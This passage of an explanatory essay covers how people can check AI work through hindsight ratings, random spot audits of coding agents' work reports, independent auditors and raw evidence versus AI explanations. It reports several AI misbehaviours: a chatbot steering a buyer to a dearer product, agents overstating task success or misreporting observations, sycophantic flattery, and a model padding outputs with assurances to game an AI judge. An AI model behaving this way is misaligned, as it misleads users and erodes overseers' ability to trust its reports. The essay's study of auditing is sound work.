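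A chatbot can also exploit what the customer doesn't find out. In a failure case from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. His utility was 770/950, or 0.81. He would find that the racks adjusted and could reasonably be satisfied, without learning that he had overpaid by $180. The researchers also tested hindsight in which the judge sees all the information about the outcome. That could expose the cheaper option, but few principals would have such information.

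### Following people for weeks or months

In several recent experiments, researchers waited for real consequences. Most of these experiments measured AI's effects on people rather than whether later ratings were more accurate, but they show some of the difficulties of waiting.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Measuring the advice by how many people followed it would have made it look successful.

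This doesn't prove that the advice was poor, because general well-being may be too broad a measure to detect good advice about one problem. But the control group was essential. People's lives change within three weeks for many reasons, and a principal who waits and then gives a rating has no control group, so they may credit the AI with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

Early and late measurements can also disagree. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used steering vectors, a method for adjusting a model's behavior, to make an AI seek a closer relationship with its users. This AI lifted people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided closeness, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions and did not lead to better psychological or social health.

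Waiting doesn't guarantee that people will correct their judgment of an AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal topics for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. Users of the flattering AI were more inclined than users of the neutral one to seek advice from AI relative to friends and family. This shift appeared early and lasted all three weeks, largely because people felt understood. A later rating is better informed only if the judge has seen something happen in the meantime and can connect it to the advice.

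Ratings from ordinary use also support this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined over 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They used AI classifiers to flag conversations that might distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

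The ratings dropped well below average where users appeared to have already acted on such help against their own values, for example by sending a partner or relative messages that the AI had drafted. Many of these users regretted it at once. But when users had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, their ratings stayed above average. Most of them still held those beliefs, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships as a result.

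This evidence is only suggestive. Users choose whether to rate, and one rating covers a whole conversation. More importantly, the classifiers recognized harmful actions partly from users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret would tend to give poor ratings, so the low ratings don't measure how often people notice that an action was a mistake.

More participants also drop out when the wait is long. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of the chatbot service Character.AI, only 439 of 1,182 participants (37.1%) answered a second survey about a year after the first. Luettgau and colleagues retained about 95% of their participants after two to three weeks. If disappointed users are less likely to answer, the remaining ratings will be too favorable. The companion study used a statistical correction for this, but a company that averages late reviews may not.

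The AI can change during a long trial. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which the chatbot temporarily lost access to participants' meal records and the researchers had to retrain one of its models. Such changes make it hard to tell which version of the system produced the outcomes.

### Running both choices to the end

Researchers can sometimes replay a software agent's decision to see where each option leads. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses this to test judgment about the next step in a long task. A judge sees the task, everything the agent has done so far, and neutral descriptions of two possible next steps, and must choose the better one. An agent continues the work from each step to the end, and the benchmark's grader scores both results.

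The study also screens its questions with two checks. The first is to pick the step that looks better when given no information about the task, which can identify questions that are too easy. The second is to pick the continuation that came out better after seeing both in full, with the grader's results. This can identify pairs whose outcomes don't settle the question.

This procedure avoids the problem of the customer who leaves the store, because it lets us compare the judge's choice with what the rejected option would have achieved. For a small task, a principal could do something similar by having two agents prepare the same spreadsheet, running both on last year's figures, and seeing which gets the known totals right. But this requires a reliable way to grade the final result, which she may not have for a strategy document. A single run can also mislead her, because an agent may take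 a sensible step and then make an unrelated mistake. Running each option several times would show whether the difference is stable.

### When a good result makes a decision look better

Knowing how things turned out can also make judgments worse. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision more highly because it ended well, even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five experiments with students.

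In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The doctor knew the same risk in both versions, so the decision was equally good.

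The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they hadn't done so, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points on average. Telling judges to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't. To rule this out, another experiment used gambles whose odds were fully known. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. Seeing the result of the rejected option can therefore bias a judge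 too. This matters for any procedure that runs both options to the end.

In one experiment, 111 students in a decision-making course that Baron taught imagined that a fellow student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown share of red cards. In one condition, the fellow student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one.

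If the first card was black, switching made sense, because a black card suggested that the mystery deck had fewer red cards. If it was red, he had a reason to stay. He therefore made better decisions when he lost. But when he won both times, 13 students became more willing to let him choose for them again and one became less willing. When he lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The rest didn't change their minds.

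Most of these groups were small, but the effect seems robust. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people, after publishing their plan in advance. They compared the ratings of different people instead of having each person judge every case, and outcomes again affected the ratings.

### When to judge by the outcome

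The result is the right thing to judge when it reveals a fact that was already settled at delivery. Whether the television had 8K was settled the day the customer bought it. The contract that the agent left out already contained a renewal clause, and the owner only learned of it from the invoice, so she can revise her verdict on the list without worrying about luck. The shopping experiment tested only this kind of outcome, so its results may not apply to decisions whose outcomes depend on chance.

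Luck matters when the result depends partly on events after the work is delivered. Suppose the owner asks an agent to recommend a new supplier, and the supplier's warehouse burns down two months later. If her goal was to have a supplier who delivers, the work failed to meet it. But the agent may still have chosen well, and she may have been right to accept its recommendation. She needs to judge separately whether she got what she wanted and whether the choice was sound given the information available at the time.

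The result can be legitimate evidence even for the second verdict. Baron and Hershey's students had all the relevant information that the decision maker had, so the outcome could add nothing. But when a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result makes it more likely that the decision maker ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey consider outcomes especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Someone who relies on an agent's work report is in a similar position, whether or not the agent has such a motive, because the report may misstate what the agent examined.

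A single outcome usually deserves little weight, however. Suppose a careful agent's recommendations fail 8% of the time and a careless agent's fail 16% of the time, and the owner thinks she is equally likely to have hired either one. One failure should raise her estimate that the agent is careless from 50% to 67%. One success should raise her estimate that it is careful only from 50% to about 52%, since careless agents usually succeed too. After ten successes in a row, that estimate should still be only 71%. An owner who becomes confident after one good result makes the same mistake as Baron and Hershey's students.

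Simulation has an advantage because waiting produces one outcome, while a simulator can produce hundreds. The hindsight value in Liang and colleagues' formula averages over possible outcomes, so a lucky result counts only in proportion to its probability. A judge who sees one simulated disaster might still overreact to it, as the students did to the patient's death. Showing the judge how often each result occurred would be safer, though these studies didn't test that.

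For some tasks, past records can replace a simulation. The owner's bank statements show which suppliers charged her for another year without a new order. She can compare them with the agent's list the day she receives it, and if one of those suppliers is missing, she can check its contract. The statements don't depend on anything the agent told her, but they won't show a contract she signed this year that hasn't renewed yet.

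For work that she can't test in this way, she can write down her verdict at delivery, her reasons, and her estimate of the chance that the work will succeed. Baron and Hershey cite a 1975 study by Fischhoff, in which people who knew how something had turned out overestimated how likely that outcome had seemed to people who didn't know. A dated note protects her from this when she revisits the decision. If she estimated a 10% chance of failure and the work then fails, she can ask whether that estimate was reasonable given what she had seen, rather than whether she should have known the work would fail.

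## How much do independent spot audits of the AI's claims catch?

Bank statements can reveal a contract missing from the agent's list, but they can't show whether the agent read all 40 contracts as it claimed. Somebody has to check that against the records of the agent's work. Checking every claim in a long report could take more time than the owner saved by using an agent, so a spot audit checks only a random sample of claims.

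### Turning a report into checkable claims

A spot audit has four steps:

1. Split the report into statements that somebody can check one at a time. "I went through all 40 contracts and found three that renew automatically" becomes 80 claims, because it implies, for each contract, that the agent read it and that it does or doesn't renew.
2. Draw a random sample of these claims after the agent has delivered the report, so that the agent can't prepare for particular checks.
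3. Compare each sampled claim with the records, such as the contract itself or the action log.
4. Mark each claim as supported, unfaithful or unresolved.

How the owner splits the report into claims limits what the audit can find. If she samples only from the three contracts on the list, she may find one that doesn't belong there, but she can't find one that the agent left out. Agents often don't mention gaps in their work, as on OverclaimBench, so she also has to treat the omission of each of the other 37 contracts as a claim that it doesn't belong on the list. This is easy because she knows there are 40 contracts. Auditing a market report for a missing competitor is harder, since nobody has a complete list of what the report should cover.

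The auditor also needs a rule for doubtful cases. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) accepted a claim only if the records supported its full scope, under the conditions and for the version of the work that the claim referred to. They did not label a claim unfaithful just because there was no test for it. When the evidence was no longer available, they left the claim unresolved. An auditor should report unresolved claims separately, because counting them as true favors the agent and counting them as false penalizes it for missing records.

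### How many claims to check

Suppose that a share $p$ of the claims is false, and that the auditor notices a share $s$ of the false claims she examines. The second number is her sensitivity. A single random check exposes a false claim with probability $ps$ and finds nothing with probability $1 - ps$. The chance that $n$ independent checks all find nothing is $(1 - ps)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one false claim found}) = 1 - (1 - ps)^n.$$

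If 5% of the claims are false and the auditor never misses one, 59 checks give her a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she catches only 80% of the false claims she examines, she needs 74 checks. The number rises quickly as false claims become rarer:

| Share of claims that are false | Checks for a 95% chance, perfect auditor | Checks for a 95% chance, auditor who catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 18 |
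| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of claims, so 59 checks work as well for 100,000 claims as for 10,000, which makes sampling attractive for large jobs. In a small set, each check that finds nothing noticeably raises the chance that the next one will find an error, so the auditor needs fewer checks than the formula gives, but she may still need to check most of the set. If the agent was wrong about whether two of the 40 contracts renew, the owner has to read 31 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, so she might as well read all 40.

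Sampling is better at catching widespread problems. If the agent skipped nine of the 40 contracts, the owner has about a 95% chance of finding at least one it never opened by looking up ten random contracts in the action log. If she finds one, she has good reason to distrust the whole list.

An audit that finds no false claims can still miss many. If a perfect auditor checks 59 claims and finds none false, she can be fairly confident that at most 5% of all the claims are false. In a report with 1,000 claims, 50 could still be false. A small audit that finds one false claim also gives only a rough estimate of how many others there are. If one claim in a sample of 20 is false, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false claims runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

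### The one expensive mistake

A random sample is bad at finding a single error, however serious it is. If exactly one of $N$ claims is false, $n$ checks find it with probability $sn/N$. Suppose the agent opened every contract but overlooked the renewal clause in the most expensive one. If the owner carefully reads ten contracts chosen at random, she has a 25% chance of finding the mistake. With 1,000 contracts and 59 checks, her chance would be about 6%.

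She can do better by checking every claim that a costly decision depends on and sampling the rest. She might read the ten largest contracts and ten of the other 30, chosen at random. If she reads carefully, she would catch an overlooked clause in any of the ten largest and have a one-in-three chance of catching one in a given smaller contract. She still needs the random sample because she may be wrong about which contracts matter.

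Yang and colleagues also recommend concentrating on claims that decide what a team accepts or puts into use. In one of their cases, an agent wrote that a fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a shared program). The team had accepted the pull request over an hour before the agent created the fix, so the shared program didn't contain it. A developer who believed the agent might have stopped worrying about a fault that was still there. Another agent did less harm when it reported that a to-do list had grown from six items to 14, when it had grown to ten.

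### What false claims look like

To see what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They selected 395 claims about the work that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. They couldn't tell from the records what had gone wrong in 56 of these, and they sorted the other 339 into four categories, with some claims in more than one.

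| Category | Claims, out of 339 | Example | What an auditor should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project | Which of the required results do the records establish, and under which conditions? |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list of ten | What number, action or verdict does the record show? |
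| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without ruling out the others | What evidence separates this cause from the alternatives? |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a check of the old one | Does the evidence concern this version? |

Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had combined two sets of changes and passed 225 tests, but it sent the result to the wrong place. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried the plugin with the real program, it hung.

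An auditor who only confirms that the tests ran and passed would approve both reports, so her sensitivity depends on whether she also asks what the tests establish. In 56 of the 339 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result like this as proof that the whole thing worked. In 110, it claimed that something was complete or correct when a required part was missing, and in 71 it promised behavior under conditions that its program didn't handle.

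The 69.3% is a share of the false claims that users noticed and agents admitted. Users are likely to notice when a feature fails, but they may never learn that an explanation was wrong. Overstated success could therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims.

### How many reports contain one

Yang and colleagues used a different sample to measure how common unfaithful claims are. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the records, and another verified the verdicts. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

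At that rate, an auditor who checks five random reports has about a 90% chance of finding at least one with an unfaithful claim ($1 - (1 - 0.3724)^5$). If she notices the problem in only 80% of the bad reports, her chance is still 83%.

After five spot checks, a principal will probably know that the agent sometimes misreports, but not which of the unchecked reports are false. To decide whether to accept one report, she has to check that report. This is often feasible, because the coding reports in the study had about six checkable claims each. Sampling helps more with very long reports, or when she is deciding how closely to supervise an agent that has produced hundreds of reports.

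When she samples from many reports, her chance of catching an unfaithful claim depends on how she draws the claims. About one claim in five was unfaithful, judging from the study's later figures, but these claims were concentrated in 37% of the reports. Checking every claim in one random report, about six on average, exposes an unfaithful one 37% of the time. Checking six claims drawn at random from a large set of reports exposes one about 75% of the time.

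Agents in other settings may have quite different rates. SWE-chat covers developers who work on public projects and chose to share their logs, and who are probably early adopters. The true share of reports with an unfaithful claim may also be higher than 37%, because the researchers could not resolve some claims. They describe their figure as a result for the reports they sampled, not as an estimate for the whole collection.

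The study also followed 286 cases after users challenged a claim. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded time. A few very long cases raised the average time; the median was 5.57 minutes. Recorded time covers the agent's responses and the programs it ran but not the gap before each new user message, so it doesn't measure human labor. Some of it went into finishing work that the agent had wrongly called complete, which somebody would have had to do anyway. The study doesn't measure how long it takes to check a claim initially, so it can't show whether audits save time overall.

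### An automatic auditor

If an AI system could check every claim cheaply, auditors wouldn't need to sample. Yang and colleagues built a claim checker called FaithDetector using OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the records that precede it, but nothing the user or the agent wrote afterwards. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for problems in the four categories, and gives a verdict on each claim with evidence and reasons.

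As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They compared both methods with the researchers' own verdicts on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims that it flagged (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
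| Share of faithful claims that it wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Share of unflagged claims that were unfaithful | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding unfaithful claims (88.91% for FaithDetector) and one for recognizing faithful claims (97.21%). Each F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is therefore different from accuracy, the share of correct verdicts. The percentages imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. A program that approved every claim would be right about 79% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 44%.

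The fourth row is more useful to a principal. Before any check, a claim had about a 20.5% chance of being unfaithful. That chance fell to 3.3% if FaithDetector didn't flag the claim, and to 9.8% if the baseline didn't flag it. The baseline missed two in five unfaithful claims, so simply asking a strong model to look for mistakes is a much weaker audit than you would expect from the baseline's macro-F1 of 80%.

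Some of FaithDetector's alarms were also wrong. In one case, an agent had written that an installation command created a certain file. The researchers accepted this because the command normally creates the file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed it. A detector that wrongly flags 2.2% of faithful claims will raise at least one false alarm in about 74% of reports that contain 59 claims, all of them faithful. Somebody therefore has to check the evidence behind an alarm before rejecting the work.

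The study measured the detector's verdicts, not people's. Nobody has tested whether developers who see those verdicts accept less bad work, or whether they approve unflagged claims without checking them.

### Does the auditor share the agent's blind spots?

An independent auditor has no reason to favor the agent and doesn't make the same mistakes. Two copies of one model may make the same mistakes even if nobody intends any bias. Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of false claims. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. If they always miss the same claims, 20% will still get through. Auditing a larger sample doesn't solve this, because an auditor who can't recognize some kind of false claim will approve it every time.

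FaithDetector's results don't show how well a model can audit itself, because GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to have written the reports it checked. SWE-chat appeared before OpenAI released Astra. Astra caught 60% of unfaithful claims with one set of instructions and 87% with another, so at least some of an auditor's misses come from its instructions. The two procedures differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the list of categories made the difference. The researchers also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, in which case the 87% is too high.

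AI judges may also mistake confident wording for evidence of success. Yang and colleagues cite research in which AI judges relied on confident closing statements as a sign of success. They also describe Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated software environments learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. The owner can reduce this risk by giving the auditor the records and one bare claim at a time, without the rest of the agent's report.

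She can also measure how often the auditor misses false claims. Suppose that 20% of the claims are false and the auditor misses a fifth of those. Just under 5% of the claims it approves will be false, so she would have to recheck 62 approved claims for a 95% chance of finding a false one. If she instead plants false claims among those the auditor checks, she needs only 14 for the same chance of seeing it miss one. She could, for example, read a few contracts herself and reverse what the list says about them. The planted errors should resemble real ones, or the auditor may find them too easily.

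Some coding agents can start a second agent to check their work. The first agent writes the checker's instructions and chooses what the checker sees. Even if the checker is a different model, the user learns its verdict only from the agent being audited.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they inspect

Economists have tested what happens when human auditors have a similar problem. Gujarat, India, requires highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits by private firms. Each plant picked and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost about 40,000. This suggests that auditors often reported measurements they hadn't taken.

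Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of each auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
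- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took measurements at plants that had kept the old system, without warning their auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 5%.

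This result concerns accuracy, because the auditors' claims could be checked against the back-checks. Some false reporting continued under the reform. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while 14% of the engineers' readings fell there.

The auditors became more accurate because they had less reason to lie, not because they became more skilled. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. An AI auditor that misreads an action log by mistake won't necessarily improve if somebody else chooses and pays for it.

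The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers made them all together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if auditors were back-checked but not randomly assigned, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, since plants would keep hiring the lenient ones. Weaker evidence suggests that two of the changes had effects of their own. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and at plants under the old system, auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately.

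For the owner, the closest equivalent is to choose the auditor herself, send it the contracts and the log directly, and recheck some of its verdicts. Duflo and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument by the economist Rahman that a principal should sometimes secretly change the facts and see whether the auditor reports the change, which is the same idea as planting false claims.

The Gujarat reform also deterred pollution. About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others on average. Almost all of the drop came from the most polluting plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned the truth. Accurate audits changed the plants' behavior because somebody acted on the findings.

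### When the threat of an audit does the work

An experiment in Indonesia shows deterrence more directly. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were about to build roads with public money. In randomly chosen areas, officials learned before construction that government auditors were certain to examine their project, compared with a chance of about 4% elsewhere. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public village meeting.

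Olken measured how much money went missing without relying on the auditors. His engineers dug samples from each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors established local prices and wages. He compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material is always lost during building, so he also built four short test roads to find out how much loss was normal.

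About 28% of the spending on roads was missing in villages without the certain audit, and about 19% in villages with it. The difference ranges from 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method of calculation, and Olken puts it at about eight. This difference is more certain than the totals, which depend on the assumed normal losses. Olken's engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits. Villages that had already been audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit, so the threat itself seems to have reduced the losses.

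The audits were less effective at establishing the truth. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but mostly a breach of procedure, such as a poorly kept ledger or missing receipts, which doesn't prove theft. Finding something wrong almost everywhere gives a principal little help in deciding which work to reject. Villages with better scores for paperwork did have less money missing, but the auditors' scores for construction quality were not associated with missing money.

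Officials may also have moved their misconduct to areas the auditors didn't check. The auditors didn't examine hiring, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in others. Olken considers whether officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but finds some evidence that the hiring was a substitute for stealing.

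These deterrent effects may not carry over to AI agents. The Indonesian officials could lose an election or be shamed in front of their neighbors, and the effect was strongest where the village head faced reelection within two years. An audit can change what an AI agent writes only if the agent knows about the audit or was trained with rewards for accurate reports. Yang and colleagues propose sending the detector's findings back to the agent and using them in training, but haven't tested either idea. They warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Training that penalizes only false claims could also teach agents to leave things out, which would make their reports harder to audit.

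An audit can also change how carefully other people check. In some of the same villages, Olken invited hundreds of residents to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average, this had little effect. But *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a later draft paper that builds on his experiment, reports that involving residents greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit and had no effect in audited villages. Gonzalez and her coauthors argue that people who expect an effective official audit put less effort into their own monitoring.

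If the same happens with AI work, telling the bookkeeper that an auditor has approved the list could make him read it less carefully. The owner could ask for his verdict before telling him the audit result.

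## Is raw evidence a better guide than the AI's own explanation?

A good explanation from the agent can make a bookkeeper read less carefully, just as an auditor's approval can. Suppose the agent writes that one of the 40 contracts doesn't renew because it runs for a fixed term of two years. The owner can judge whether this sounds right, or she can open the contract, which is the raw evidence. If the agent misread the contract, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake.

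Reading the evidence takes longer than reading the AI's explanation, and the owner may misread either one. Several experiments have compared people who judged AI output with the help of evidence, an explanation or both. Average accuracy is often similar across the groups, but they differ most when the AI is wrong, which is when the owner most needs her own judgment.

### Convincing explanations of false claims

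In an early experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge whether statements were true, such as one about the number of Neptune's moons. The statements had been written to fool readers. One group saw only the statement. The other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which had received the same paragraphs, both, or two GPT-3.5 explanations that argued for opposite answers.

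People with the paragraphs were right 73% of the time and people with the explanation 74%, compared with 59% for people who had neither. The explanation was much faster to use, at 1.0 minute per statement against 2.5. But the similar averages hid a large difference:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 61% | 49% |
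| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Many said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Those who resisted it mostly did so because it contradicted itself.

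Showing people the paragraphs along with the explanation didn't reliably protect them from over-reliance, although they spent about as long as the group that had only the paragraphs. Showing arguments for both answers reduced over-reliance, but people then lost much of the benefit of a correct explanation. In one example, the model generated arguments for and against a false statement that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. One argument repeated the false ranking and the other correctly put him fifth, but without a source, readers couldn't tell which number was made up.

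GPT-3.5 is now far behind current models, and its explanations gave the right answer only 78% of the time. If the accuracy rates in the table held, people would be more accurate on average with explanations than with paragraphs whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would be about 84% accurate with explanations and 78% with paragraphs.

That seems to favor explanations for today's models. But the AI alone would then be 95% accurate, so a principal would do better to accept everything than to ask a person. The main reason to involve a person is to catch the 5% the AI gets wrong, and people with explanations were worst at that. The rates might also change with better models, whose wrong explanations may be rarer but harder to detect.

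### Sentences on which the AI was unsure

One way around this problem is to use people only where the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested this with 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They built an AI fact-checker that worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
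2. It searched the web for pages that supported or contradicted each claim.
3. It selected word-for-word quotations from the search results.
4. It explained, claim by claim, what the quotations showed.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs with formatting errors and took the majority verdict. They used the share of outputs that agreed with the majority as a confidence score. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people who worked without it but could search the web.

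The fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, and it was right about only 60.5% of these. A majority vote of unassisted people was right about 71.3%. The researchers then gave ten separate groups, with about 72 people in each, different parts of the fact-checker's output to see what would help on these sentences. Three of the groups show the main result:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
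|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row because the paper shows this share only in a chart. Jain and colleagues report the unassisted baseline as 69.3% in a chart caption but 67.3% in the statistical appendix. Only 67.3% is consistent with the accuracy rates for right and wrong verdicts, so the quotations probably raised accuracy by six percentage points rather than four.

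Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Verdicts with reasoning helped more when the AI was right, but they led to over-reliance when it was wrong.

The quotations may have helped because the fact-checker could find the right page and still draw the wrong conclusion, and a person who reads only the quotation can draw a better one. Selecting the quotations also seems to have mattered, because people who saw the search results without them did about as well as people with no help (68.7%).

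Other ways of presenting the AI's view did no better. People who saw a verdict with a confidence score relied too much on the verdict, even though the score was fairly accurate and low for all these sentences. People who saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts were right 64.9% of the time, the lowest of the ten groups. They had about twice as much to read as any other group and may have stopped paying attention.

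### Sending the unsure cases to people

Jain and colleagues then combined the AI's verdicts with those of people who saw its quotations. They kept the AI's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was above 62%. Several people rated each of the other 280 using the search results and quotations, and the researchers took the majority verdict. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in this round, and the majority was right about 84.5% of the sentences.

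The AI's accuracy on the sentences it kept works out at about 92.4%, so the overall accuracy is

$$\frac{1638 \times 0.924 + 280 \times 0.845}{1918} \approx 0.91.$$

The paper reports 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when people rated the 280 sentences without help and 87.7% for the AI alone. Across 1,918 sentences, that means about 167 mistakes, down from about 236 with the AI alone.

About 125 of the remaining mistakes were in sentences that no person checked because the AI was confident in its wrong answers. A principal who copies this method should therefore spot-check some of the confident answers. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

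Some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may also have come from practice rather than the quotations. The researchers opened the final round to people who had taken part before, while the unassisted ratings came from the first round of the study.

The owner's agent may not come with a reliable confidence score, but she could have it review the contracts several times, then read every contract on which the runs disagree herself. As with the fact-checker, this wouldn't reveal a clause that the agent misreads the same way every time.

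### Why the gain vanished with practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who had by then done more fact-checking. Without help, the raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences, their unaided accuracy was 74.1%, slightly higher than the 73.3% that less practiced raters had reached with quotations.

Quotations no longer made a significant difference. With the difficult sentences sent to people, overall accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. The full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

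The practiced raters may have learned to find good sources without the quotations. Less accurate raters may also have left the pool. The study can't separate these explanations, but its test of bonus pay also suggests that quotations help most when people would otherwise search less carefully.

In that test, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. With the bonus, unassisted raters got 68.9% of the difficult sentences right and raters with quotations got 72.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The bonus didn't stop people from over-relying on verdicts with reasoning.

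Raters could search the web in every condition, so the experiment compared evidence the AI had selected with evidence people found for themselves. The results therefore don't show that experienced judges can do without evidence. The owner's contracts aren't on the web, so an experienced bookkeeper would still need to see them, though he might gain little from the quotations the agent chose.

### How many wrong answers people catch

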